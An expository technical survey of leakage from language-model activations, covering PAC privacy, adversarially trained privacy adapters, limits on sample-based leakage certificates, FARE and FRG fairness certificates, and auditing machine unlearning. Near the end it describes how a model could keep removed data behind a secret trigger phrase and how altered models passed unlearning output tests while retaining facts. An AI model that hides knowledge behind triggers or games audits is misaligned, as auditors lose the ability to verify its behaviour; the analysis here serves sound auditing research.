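Differential privacy sets its noise for the two most different inputs, however unlikely they are. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy, which instead assumes that the secret comes from a stated probability distribution. The method runs the computation on many samples from the distribution, measures how much the output varies, and adds noise to match, so an output that barely depends on the secret needs hardly any noise.

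The guarantee rests on mutual information. Let p₀ be the best success rate for guessing something about the secret S without seeing the output, and p the success rate after seeing the output M. Then

p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S; M).

Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, calculate that if blind guessing succeeds half the time, an information budget of 0.25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) limits every attack to an 83.8% success rate, and a budget of about 0.001 nats limits it to 52.2%.

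To stay within a budget of B nats, the method finds the directions in which the output varies. If λᵢ is the variance in direction i, the noise in that direction gets the variance

√λᵢ · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …) / 2B.

The general method adds no noise in directions where the output never varies. If the output is one of two equally likely vectors a distance D apart, it varies in only one direction, with variance D²/4, so the noise variance is D²/(8B), where B is the leakage budget in nats. Limiting an observer to 55% accuracy in guessing which vector was used allows a budget of 0.005 nats, which gives a noise standard deviation of about 5D. The exact calculation gave 4D, so the general method needs only a little more noise here. According to Xiao and Devadas, the total noise can stay constant as the number of coordinates grows, whereas worst-case methods need noise that grows with the square root of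 that number.

The developer has to know the distribution of the secret, which is easy if the developer creates that distribution. Zhu and colleagues protect the membership of a training set by including each record with a probability of 50%. They then know exactly how likely every possible training set is, and can train a model on each set in a limited collection to see how the predictions vary. An untrusted user may choose each question after seeing the previous answers, so the system tracks what a perfect observer would know and recalculates the noise for every answer. The total leakage is then at most the sum of the information budgets for each answer. With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per answer, Zhu and colleagues' image classifier was 87.79% accurate, and after a million answers nobody could tell with more than 51.08% accuracy whether a given record was in the training set.

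Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, extended this to written text. They trained 128 small add-ons to the language model GPT-2 on overlapping halves of a private collection and secretly picked one as the real add-on. All 128 vote on each token, and the system adds noise only where they disagree. The same limit of 51.08% holds after a million tokens. But a planted passage that the model had memorised appeared in the output about as often as before. The theorem limits only what the output reveals about which half of the collection the real add-on was trained on, so it doesn't stop the model from printing the collection's contents.

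Both systems protect only what users receive, so whoever runs the server can still read the activations inside the models. The same theorem could cover activations, but its guarantee depends on the distribution of the secret, which nobody knows if the secret is the user's prompt. A developer could assume a distribution, but the guarantee would then fail to the extent that real prompts differ from it.

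### A bottleneck that is still too wide

Noise makes a model's answers vary and often makes them worse, so Noorbakhsh and colleagues tried to limit leakage without it. They placed a small network, called a privacy adapter, after each of a language model's first four layers, which run on the user's device. Each adapter compresses every token's vector, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-2-7B, to 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers and then expands it again. The expanded vector replaces the original and goes to the next layer or, after the fourth layer, to the server.

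The adapters train against an attacker, a network with about 181 million parameters that is trained to identify each token from its protected vector. The attacker takes three training steps, and then the adapters take one that makes the attacker's predictions worse while keeping the model's next-token predictions accurate. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight privacy gets.

The researchers support the design with a bound for all attackers. By Fano's inequality, if all prompts of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens are equally likely, the probability of recovering the whole prompt is at most

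(I(A; prompt) + 1) / (n · log₂ V).

A bottleneck of r numbers with b bits each can carry at most r·b bits per token, so the mutual information is at most n·r·b. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, or about 15 bits per token, and the experiments used prompts of 32 tokens. With a width of 512 and 10 bits per number, the bottleneck can carry 5,120 bits per token, and the bound becomes

(32 × 512 × 10 + 1) / (32 × 14.97) ≈ 342.

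The upper bound on the probability of recovering the prompt is therefore 342, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. A width of 256 gives a bound of 171. Even with a single bit per number, a width of 512 would give about 34. The bound drops below 1 only if the bottleneck carries fewer than about 15 bits per token. At 10 bits per number, that requires a width of 1, which gives a bound of 0.67. The bound also assumes that all prompts are equally likely, which is false for real text, where an attacker can guess common phrases without seeing any activations.

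If the task is simple, a channel can be narrow enough to limit what any observer learns. If the clinic's device decided whether a message is urgent and sent only that answer, nobody could learn more than one bit about the message from it. But in split inference the server has to continue the text, so the channel has to carry roughly what the text says.

Reducing the width doesn't by itself remove much information either. A fixed projection from 4,096 numbers to 256 discards almost all directions, but the 32,000 tokens can still map to 32,000 different points. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues applied such a projection to medical text, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 82.6%. Their adapters' protection must therefore come mainly from the training against an attacker.

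### Why a failed attacker proves little

Like any trained probe, an attacker gives only a lower bound on leakage. Suppose the attacker outputs a probability for every possible token, and let its loss be the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. This loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty that truly remains after seeing the activations, so

I(A; token) ≥ H(token) − loss.

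If a token carries 15 bits of uncertainty and the attacker's loss is 12 bits, the activations leak at least 3 bits. A better attacker might have a loss of 2 bits, which would raise this lower bound to 13 bits. Training the adapters to raise the attacker's loss lowers the bound but may not reduce the actual leakage.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues describe their training as reducing an upper bound on the mutual information. They state that, for any attacker, this bound is the attacker's average log-probability for the right prompt minus its average for prompts paired with activations at random. The bound can't hold for every attacker, because one that ignores the activations gets the same average in both cases, and the formula would then imply that no activations leak anything. It does hold for a perfect attacker, but nobody can tell whether a trained network is close to perfect.

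The researchers acknowledge a related gap. Their attacker looks at one position at a time, although attention has already spread information about each token to later positions. They call its loss a substitute for total leakage and leave an attacker that reads the whole sequence to future work.

Their experiment with another kind of adapter shows that an attacker's failure can be misleading. A residual adapter adds a correction δ(h) to the original vector h instead of replacing it. If no two vectors end up at the same place, the result is invertible and, like MiMiC's map, removes no information. This is guaranteed when the distance between any two corrections is at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of the distance between the original vectors. For example, the correction −0.9h shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length, which an observer can undo by multiplying by ten.

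With residual adapters, the attacker used in training identified only about 50% of the tokens. A new attacker, trained after the researchers froze the adapters, identified more than 85%. The adapters had learned to block the first attacker without removing the information about the tokens.

The bottleneck adapters held up better. With a width of 256 and equal weight on privacy and prediction, fresh attackers of the same general type recovered between 54% and 63% of the tokens, depending on the kind of text, compared with 89% to 97% without a defence. Perplexity rose from 26 to 60 on medical text and from 34 to 90 on airline reviews. The choice of attacker still matters. The paper's comparison with other defences gives 50.8% for airline reviews, but its detailed results list that figure under the attacker used in training, while the fresh attacker recovered 63.4%.

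## Can a certificate be computed from a sample of activations?

Suppose a developer trains a dozen fresh attackers on the clinic's protected activations, and none can tell the patient's sex. A thirteenth attacker might still succeed. A certificate would rule this out. It is an upper limit on leakage that the developer calculates from a sample of labelled activations, using a method that gives too low a limit for at most, say, 5% of samples. For a yes/no secret, the certificate should limit the total variation distance between the two groups' activations, because this distance equals the advantage of the best possible observer.

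Whether a sample can yield a useful certificate depends mostly on how many different values the observer might receive. Ordinary statistics is enough for ten possible values, but no method works for a language model's activations without assumptions that the sample can't confirm.

### Why a failed search proves so little

A single attacker's accuracy is easy to measure from a sample. If the attacker guesses right on 60% of 10,000 fresh, balanced examples, its true accuracy is probably between 59% and 61%, so the best attacker's advantage is at least about 0.18. But a certificate needs an upper bound on the best attacker's advantage, and the sample may contain no evidence of what that attacker knows.

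Suppose someone tosses a coin for every possible message and records the results in a table that sets each message's secret bit. If the activations determine the message, an observer who has the table always learns the secret, so the total variation distance is 1. An auditor with a million labelled examples knows only a million entries, and new messages almost never repeat old ones, so any classifier trained on the examples does no better than chance. The sample would look the same if the secret were a fresh coin toss each time and nothing leaked. A valid certificate computed from the sample must therefore allow for full leakage in both cases.

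Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove that if an encoder never maps two inputs to the same output, then for some distribution of inputs the best observer has an advantage of 1 while every auditor with a finite sample detects no leakage. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that language models are almost always such encoders. Encoders that map some inputs to the same output can have the same problem. The auditor's error shrinks at a useful rate only if the number of distinct outputs stays below roughly n/ln n, where n is the number of examples. For a million examples, the limit is about 72,000 outputs.

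Even a lower bound on mutual information is hard to certify from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a method's lower bound is correct with 99% confidence for every distribution, then from N samples it will almost never give a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples this cap is about 47 bits, whereas a thousand-token prompt can carry thousands of bits. The proof uses the birthday paradox. If a quantity has many more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N rarely contains a repeat, so the sample looks the same however many more values there are.

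An upper bound on I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A) requires a lower bound on H(S | A), the uncertainty about S that remains after the best possible prediction from A. Proving that lower bound requires showing that no predictor can reduce the uncertainty below it. McAllester and Stratos compare such results to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and say that nobody should be surprised that they are infeasible.

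They suggest estimating the mutual information between X and Y by training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. On artificial data with 106 nats of mutual information, the estimate was 104 nats, while one popular lower bound gave 4.85. But either model may be far from the best possible, so the estimate can be too high or too low. For randomly paired news articles, it was −2.4 bits, although mutual information is never negative.

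A sample will probably also miss very rare events, which can greatly raise the average leakage. In *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020) construct two quantities that are independent except in very rare cases, when one copies the other so precisely that the average information they share can be as large as one likes. Storing activations as 16-bit numbers limits this effect, because a vector of 4,096 such numbers holds at most 65,536 bits. Full disclosure in one case in a million therefore adds at most 0.07 bit to the average.

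Pichler and colleagues show that confidence limits can be computed if the values lie in a known range and their probability density changes no faster than a known rate. No sample can confirm these assumptions. The method divides each coordinate's range into intervals and counts the examples in each combination of intervals, so it needs many more examples than combinations. Even two intervals for each of 4,096 coordinates give about 10¹²³³ combinations.

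Practical estimators do better when similar outputs usually come from the same secret. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, estimate the best observer's error with nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose error approaches it as the sample grows. On an artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, one such classifier needed 333 examples for an accurate estimate, while counting how often each output occurred needed 35,016. On a system designed to mislead it, the classifier needed 29,863 and counting needed 22,908. Cherubin and colleagues could check accuracy because they knew the true error for these systems, but they stress that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy for a finite sample. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) also reports that estimators often need many more samples than the theoretical minimum.

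### What usable information can certify

A developer can make the problem easier by promising protection only against a stated family of decoders. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of mutual information for this purpose. Each decoder f in a family V turns an activation into probabilities for the possible secrets. Let H_V(S | A) be the lowest average value of −log f(S | A) that any decoder in V achieves, and H_V(S) the lowest value without the activation. The usable information is then

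I_V(A → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | A).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder. But if V contains only decoders that can't break a cipher, a message encrypted with that cipher has almost no usable information about its contents. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply.

A sample can limit usable information from above as well as from below. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples is off by at most

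4R + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where B is the largest possible size of a decoder's log-probability and R measures how well the family can fit random noise in a sample of this size. The table of coin tosses is no longer an obstacle, because a simple family contains no decoder that knows the table.

For linear predictors, Xu and colleagues give an explicit bound on the error that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. Suppose every activation vector has length at most 1, the secret is +1 or −1, and the predictor's weights, including its constant, form a vector of length at most 1. At 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.35 nats with 10,000 examples and 0.035 nats with a million. These predictors can never extract more than 0.5 nats, so 10,000 examples certify very little, but a million can give a useful limit on leakage. That limit doesn't cover linear predictors with larger weights, which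 could exploit a difference between the activations for the two secret values that is too small for the permitted predictors to exploit.

Certifying that no neural network of a given size can read the secret is harder. Flexible families fit noise well, so R is large. The theorem also assumes that the developer has found the decoder in V that does best on the sample, but training a neural network may not find it. The leakage estimate would then be too low, as it is with any weak attacker.

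### Why software can check a masked circuit exactly

Checking a masked circuit doesn't require estimating a distribution, because its designer specifies that the random bits are fair and independent, and the circuit determines how every wire depends on them. For each input to the three-share AND gate, the encoder uses four random bits to create the shares and the gate uses three more, which gives 128 equally likely cases. A program can go through them all and check whether the values on any chosen set of wires have the same distribution for all four inputs.

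Listing cases soon becomes impossible, since 21 shares already give 250 free bits, or about 10⁷⁵ cases. CryptoExperts' *maskVerif*, a tool first designed in 2015, avoids this by simplifying formulas. It takes a masked program or hardware description and returns either a proof or a list of potential attacks. In c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z₁₂ ⊕ z₁₃, for example, the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if z₁₂ appears nowhere else among the probed values, so the tool can replace the sum with a fresh random bit and continue with the other probed wires. If no secret remains, the set of probed wires is safe. Sometimes the rules fail to simplify a safe set, which causes a false alarm.

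*SILVER*, by Knichel, Sasdrich and Moradi, avoids these false alarms by computing the distributions exactly. Their tool stores the formula for each wire as a decision diagram, a graph that merges repeated cases. These diagrams are often compact, but in the worst case their size grows exponentially with the number of bits.

The number of sets to check is also a problem for both tools. A circuit with 10,000 wires has about 50 million pairs, 167 billion triples and 416 trillion sets of four. Designers therefore check small gadgets and use composition theorems for the rest. A similar tool could check activations only under an assumed distribution of prompts, because nobody specifies what people will write.

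### A certificate from counting

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, avoid the impossibility results by restricting the encoder. It sorts inputs into k cells and outputs the same representation for everything in a cell. A later predictor, whatever its design, can then only choose an answer for each cell. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the proportions of the two groups that fall in cell i, the best observer always guesses the group with the larger proportion. Its balanced accuracy, meaning the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is

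½ · [max(p₁, q₁) + … + max(pₖ, qₖ)] = (1 + TV) / 2.

The developer therefore has to estimate only 2k proportions.

Jovanović and colleagues designed FARE for fairness, where a data owner wants to ensure that no recipient of the encoded data can build a predictor that treats two groups very differently. The largest possible gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions is again the total variation distance, so the same certificate limits both unfairness and leakage.

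The cells are the leaves of a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether they are older than 24. An ordinary tree chooses questions that help with the task. FARE also favours questions that keep the two groups evenly mixed within each leaf, and a setting controls how much weight this mixing gets.

Once the tree is fixed, FARE uses the training data to bound each group's share of the population, and separate data to bound each group's share within every cell. For a cell with 50 men and 50 women, a standard exact method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) puts the true share of women between 40% and 60% with 95% confidence. For a cell with one man and one woman, the range is 1% to 99%. FARE uses wider intervals than these so that the bounds for all cells hold together. It then uses a third set of data to estimate how common each cell is, and averages the cells'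 bounds with those weights, adding a margin for sampling error. The complete certificate holds with 95% confidence. It needs independent samples but makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the later predictor.

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on health records and census data. The health data had about 175,000 training records and 44,000 test records, and the attribute to hide was whether a patient was over 60. With one encoder, a neural network predicted a measure of the patient's other illnesses with 79.3% accuracy. Its rates of positive predictions for the two age groups differed by 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 other predictors on the encoded data, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and the difference stayed below the limit for all of them. The certificate also guarantees that nobody can guess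 the age group from the encoded data with more than 69.6% balanced accuracy.

The census data covered about 184,000 people in California and 1.6 million across the United States. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the attribute to hide was sex. The certificates were tighter for the national dataset. The most accurate FARE encoders came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a predictor that used the original data.

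More cells make the encoding more useful but loosen the certificate. The table shows results from Jovanović and colleagues for two settings, one favouring accuracy and the other fairness.

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy (accuracy setting) | Certified limit (accuracy setting) | Accuracy (fairness setting) | Certified limit (fairness setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.138 | 73.5% | 0.028 |
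| 8 | 80.2% | 0.163 | 77.3% | 0.041 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.229 | 77.4% | 0.072 |
| 50 | 81.2% | 0.303 | 77.7% | 0.082 |

### How many cells a sample can support

A simpler calculation than FARE's shows how the certificate depends on sample size. Suppose the developer has n examples from each group. The true total variation distance is at most the distance between the observed frequencies plus the sampling error of each group. With k cells, a group's sampling error averages at most ½√(k/n), and the chance that it exceeds this by more than √(ln 200 / 2n) is at most 0.5%. With 99% confidence, therefore,

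TV ≤ observed TV + 2 · (½√(k/n) + √(ln 200 / 2n)).

For 10 cells, 10,000 examples per group and an observed distance of 0.05, the allowance for each group is about 0.032. Adding both allowances to the observed distance gives a certified limit of 0.114, so no observer can have a balanced accuracy above about 56%. The table repeats the calculation for more cells, assuming the same observed distance.

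| Cells | Certified limit with 10,000 examples per group | Examples per group needed for a limit of 0.114 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.114 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.183 | 43,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.399 | 295,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.08 (vacuous) | 2.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.08 (vacuous) | 244 million |

With a million cells and only 10,000 examples per group, the observed distance would probably not be 0.05 anyway. If both groups were spread evenly over all the cells, the true distance would be zero, but their samples would share only about 100 cells and the observed distance would be about 0.99. A classifier trained on the same sample would find no leakage. The developer could not learn much about the true distance from either result.

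Computing an upper limit on the total variation distance takes far fewer examples than estimating mutual information directly. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a general formula for the sample size, which comes to about 1.3 million examples to estimate mutual information to within 0.1 bit at 99% confidence for a yes/no secret and 10 cells. If the secret is balanced, its mutual information in bits is never larger than the total variation distance. The limit of 0.114 computed from 20,000 examples therefore also limits the leakage to 0.114 bit.

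Ordinary activations have far too many possible values for this kind of counting. A single 16-bit coordinate has 65,536 possible values, so a limit of 0.114 would take about 16 million examples per group. Two coordinates would take about a trillion examples per group. A vector of 4,096 coordinates has around 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible values.

Rounding activations only for the analysis doesn't help, because the observer still gets the exact values. The clinic's device would have to sort each message's activations into one of, say, ten cells and send only the cell number. The cell number could be enough to show how urgent the message is. If the device instead sent one of ten cells for every token, so that a server could continue the text, a six-token text would have a million possible encodings.

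### Certificates for continuous outputs

Noise allows a developer to keep continuous outputs. Gitiaux and Rangwala add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, which blurs together activations that an auditor would otherwise have to examine separately. If no activation vector is longer than C, they prove that some auditor's advantage falls short of the best observer's by at most

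2 · e^(C²/2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

on average, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples from the two groups. The number of coordinates doesn't matter. With σ equal to C and 10,000 examples per group, the shortfall is at most 0.066. The noise alone would limit an observer to 84% accuracy, so a sample can support a much stricter limit if the auditor finds little leakage.

The required sample grows quickly as the noise shrinks. If σ is a third of C, reaching the same shortfall takes about 30 million examples per group. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theorem gives only an average over possible samples, so it guarantees nothing about the particular sample a developer has. They also note that the maximum length C is hard to compute for a neural network. A device can instead enforce a maximum length by rescaling the activations, as Du and colleagues do.

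A newer method gives tighter bounds by assuming more. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, which lets the user choose both the limit and the confidence level. FRG trains an encoder, then trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output, and measures the adversary's performance on held-out data. If the upper end of the confidence interval is below the chosen limit, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

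In tests on three datasets, FRG kept unfairness below the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. FARE also met the limits reliably, but its certificates were often several times larger. But FRG's guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, while in practice the adversary is a trained network. The confidence interval covers the error in measuring that network but not the chance that a better one exists. The researchers considered upper bounds that don't depend on the adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

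Some newer guarantees, like the limits on reconstruction error, don't cover what an observer can infer about a single attribute. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, argues that a compressed encoding protects privacy because nobody can invert it. In one test, a related encoder reduced each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, and a classifier still identified the digit from them 98.61% of the time.

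### When the data change

A certificate computed from a sample holds only for the distribution that produced the sample. If the distribution within each group later shifts by a total variation distance of η, the limit can rise by 2η. For example, if 5% of each group's messages are replaced by different kinds of messages, a limit of 0.114 becomes 0.214, and an observer's balanced accuracy could reach about 61%. This could happen if the clinic started a screening programme for women and most messages about it fell into one cell. The certificate still holds if only the numbers of men and women change, because it compares the distributions within each group.

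Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE under a mild shift in the data by training it on Californian census data from 2015 and evaluating it on data from 2016. The results became somewhat worse. FRG's certificate remains valid if the encoded data are used for a new task, but Luo and colleagues leave changes in the inputs or the sensitive attribute to future work.

The clinic could recalculate its certificate regularly, which takes little computation with ten cells but requires new messages labelled with the patient's sex. It also must not use the same sample to choose an encoder and to certify it. If it tests twenty encoders and releases the one with the lowest limit, that limit may be low by luck, and the stated 95% confidence no longer applies. FRG avoids this problem by testing only one encoder and stopping if it fails.

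## Can activations show that a model has unlearned something?

Activations can show that unlearning has failed, but they can't prove that it has succeeded. That proof has to come from how the developer computed the new weights. The secret here is whether the training data included certain documents, or what those documents said, and the observer can often run the model on any prompt.

### Why zero information is the wrong target

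Suppose a novelist asks a developer to remove a memoir from a language model. The developer adjusts the weights, and an auditor trains a probe to distinguish activations for prompts about the memoir from those for prompts about other books. The probe will probably succeed even on a model that was never trained on the memoir, because the prompts contain different names and titles. Since activations almost always determine the prompt, they also determine whether the prompt is about the memoir.

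The right baseline is a model that the developer retrains from the start without the memoir. Let θᵤ be the weights after unlearning and θᵣ the weights after retraining. Both are random, because training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples. For a prompt x, the two models compute activations Aᵤ(x) and Aᵣ(x). If the activations have the same distribution, they don't reveal whether the memoir was ever in the training data. Otherwise, the total variation distance between the distributions limits how well an observer can use these activations to tell the two models apart.

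*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe may recognise a class of images from the activations of a baseline classifier that never saw it, because the class resembles others that the classifier did learn. The paper therefore retrains several models and checks, layer by layer, whether an unlearned model's probe score falls within the range of the retrained models' scores. A score above the range suggests that the method has only hidden the data, while a score below it suggests that the method erased more than retraining would, which an observer can also detect.

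A single retrained model is not enough as a baseline, because retraining gives somewhat different results each time. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) rebuilt the baselines for small language models from five families. In the typical family, the losses on 90% of the forgotten facts differed by less than about 0.9 nats between rebuilds. In the noisiest family, this figure was 2.9 nats.

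The baseline may also predict some of the forgotten facts. TOFU, a common test of unlearning, has questions about 200 fictitious authors, some of whom the model is supposed to unlearn. Yang and Yeung examined a model that was not trained on the authors to be forgotten and found that its loss on questions about them was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 nats for other made-up questions, because the remaining profiles are similar in style. So when an attacker gets such an answer from an unlearned model, it may be only a good guess.

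Yang and Yeung also prove a limit on audits that have no retrained model for comparison. Suppose the novelist's birthplace is among the facts to forget. A retrained model would know it if another document implies it, but not otherwise. An auditor who sees only the original model and the candidates for release might get the same measurements in both cases, although the right amount of forgetting differs. The auditor can choose the right candidate only if those measurements determine how well a retrained model would do.

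### What certified removal proves

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned this standard into a guarantee about the weights. Removal is certified if, for every set E of possible weights,

Pr[θᵤ ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θᵣ ∈ E] + δ,

and the same holds with θᵤ and θᵣ exchanged. This is the inequality of differential privacy, applied to two ways of producing a model.

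Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how well an observer can tell deletion from retraining for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, that train with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. The total loss is then bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Deleting a training example moves that point slightly. A Newton step, which uses the curvature of the bowl, lands within a provable distance of the new lowest point, and random noise in the training masks the remaining difference. As a simplified example, suppose the step lands within 0.01 of the retrained weights and both models carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. An observer can then correctly tell whether a model came from deletion or retraining at most 55% of the time.

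For a fixed prompt, activations are a function of the weights, so the same ε and δ apply to the activations of every layer by the data processing inequality. When ε is 0.5, δ is negligible and both procedures are equally likely, no observer can correctly identify which one produced the model more than about 62% of the time. More prompts don't weaken this limit, because all the activations come from the same weights. The limit also covers fine-tuning, so a certified model can't relearn the deleted data noticeably faster than the baseline would learn it.

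*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most certified methods need a convex loss or a single best solution, and that only a handful cover the nonconvex losses of neural networks. One of these, noisy fine-tuning, limits the size of the weights and then trains on the remaining data with added noise. Another, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training without the deleted data.

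Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested such claims on images and Shakespeare's text. They put a random half of a set of batches into the training data, trained a model, made it unlearn that half, and guessed from the result which batches it had seen. Correct guesses give a lower bound on ε. For the certified methods, the bounds were very small, which is consistent with their guarantees but doesn't prove them. For methods without a guarantee, such as fine-tuning on the remaining data, the bounds often exceeded 50. A guarantee with ε = 50 would be vacuous, because it would let an outcome be up to about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

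Unlearning with a certificate that holds for any starting weights can take as many steps as retraining. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) explains why for noisy fine-tuning. The worst-case proof requires any two starting points to lead to nearly indistinguishable models, so if the trained model leads to a good result, random weights must too. If fine-tuning took fewer steps than retraining, it would be a faster way to retrain, which contradicts the assumption that retraining already takes the fewest steps possible. The paper instead bounds how far apart the starting points are likely to be, which gives tighter guarantees.

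*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) points out that, for a similar reason, no useful method can be proven to work for every training algorithm. An algorithm might return one model if the memoir is in the training data and an unrelated one if it isn't. A method that worked for every such algorithm would have to turn both models into the same result, so it couldn't make any use of the trained model.

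The formal definition also doesn't require the unlearned model to work well. It compares the model with the output of some reference procedure on the remaining data, and this procedure need not be ordinary training. A developer who discards the model and returns fresh random weights satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Developers therefore need a separate result to show that a certified model still works.

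### Why passing tests can't prove unlearning

Developers of large language models mostly use unlearning methods without certificates and then test the model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based on outputs can establish that a model has unlearned something. One can add the original model's hidden features to any model that passes the tests and connect them to the output with zero weights. The outputs don't change, but a probe can recover everything it could recover from the original model.

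Yang and Yeung used an even simpler trick, subtracting 10 from the scores of the answer tokens in models that still retained the facts they were meant to unlearn. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered models passed the full set of output tests. Testing only the wordings used during unlearning can also mislead an auditor. Reworded questions often revealed that candidates that came acceptably close to the baseline on the original wordings still retained the facts.

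In image classifiers, unlearning can remove a class from a model's outputs without making its activations match those of retrained models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared activations using a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange the same images in the same way. On images of the forgotten class, retrained models averaged 0.800 with one another. A method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but the resulting model's similarity to the retrained models was only 0.517, lower than the original model's 0.580. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), linear probes could also recover forgotten classes, because the unlearning methods had mainly changed the final layer.

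A developer could also pass activation tests without removing the memoir. The model could keep the memoir in its weights but use it only when the prompt includes a secret phrase. On every other prompt, its activations could exactly match those of a model retrained without the memoir, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase would find nothing, however good the probes were.

### Answers that survive in hidden layers

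In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for forgotten answers at each layer of an unlearned language model. They copied the model's final step, which turns a hidden vector into scores for the next token, and trained a separate copy as a decoder for each layer. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and answers to be forgotten and tested it on the other 20%. Such a decoder can write out an answer, unlike a classifier that picks from a few options.

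After unlearning, models reproduced almost none of the text of MUSE-News, a set of news articles, in their outputs, but decoders recovered substantial parts of it from several layers. For example, one test question was in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the forgotten answers less likely, the model answered 2004, but a decoder at layer 28 produced the right year, 2005. On TOFU, almost all unlearning methods also leaked more from hidden layers than from outputs.

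The third benchmark, WMDP, covers hazardous knowledge, and Reisizadeh and colleagues used its biology questions. The unlearning method RMU pushes hidden vectors away from their usual values on the material to be forgotten. It had looked strong here because linear probes found little in the model's hidden layers. The decoders recovered much more, so the earlier result reflected the weakness of the probes.

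Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run the same decoders on a retrained model, so it is unclear how much the decoders recovered from the unlearned model and how much they learned in their own training. Each decoder has about 131 million weights for the model they used on MUSE-News. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so with a random split a decoder would train on about 16 of them and could learn an author's nationality or genre. Any competent model continuing a news article from its opening will also reproduce some of the words. An exact year is harder to guess, but one example doesn't show how often the decoders recover one.

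### A theorem with incompatible assumptions

Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain their findings. It splits the hidden state R into a part along a direction v that varies with the secret answer S, and a remainder:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)·v + ξ.

In this formula, r₀ is the average state and μ_S the average position along v for a given answer. ζ is the rest of the variation along v, and ξ the variation in all other directions. The theorem assumes that ζ is Gaussian noise with variance τ² and that ζ and ξ are independent of both S and the context C, meaning the prompt and the answer so far. It then gives a lower bound on the information about S in the hidden state and an upper bound on the information in the output token Z:

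I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S).

This ε measures how strongly the model's final step reacts to changes along v.

The assumptions contradict the paper's description of the model, in which R is a deterministic function of C. C and S together therefore determine ζ, so ζ can be independent of them only if it is constant. This means ζ can't be Gaussian noise with positive variance. If the variance is zero, the lower bound divides by zero.

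The upper bound is true but trivial. Fixing the context also fixes the next token's probabilities, and the token is then drawn from them independently of S. The left-hand side is therefore always zero, even for the original model that answers every question correctly, so it can't measure whether unlearning has suppressed anything. The conclusion that activations can contain information that outputs don't reveal is still right, but the construction by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is a sounder proof of it.

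A better experiment would make the facts random. Before training, a researcher could toss a coin for each of 1,000 invented authors to decide whether the author was born in Paris or Rome. After unlearning, the researcher would train a decoder on the model's activations for half of the authors and use it to predict the birthplaces of the others. In a model that never saw the birthplaces, the activations are independent of the coin tosses, so every decoder has an expected accuracy of exactly 50%. The researcher would therefore know the baseline without retraining, and accuracy reliably above 50% would show that information had survived.

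### Training against the decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS) to remove the information their decoders find. Unlearning usually trains a model to forget some data and keep the rest. PARS also trains decoders at four layers to reconstruct the text to be forgotten, and trains the model to make them fail. This method takes two to three times as long as NPO alone.

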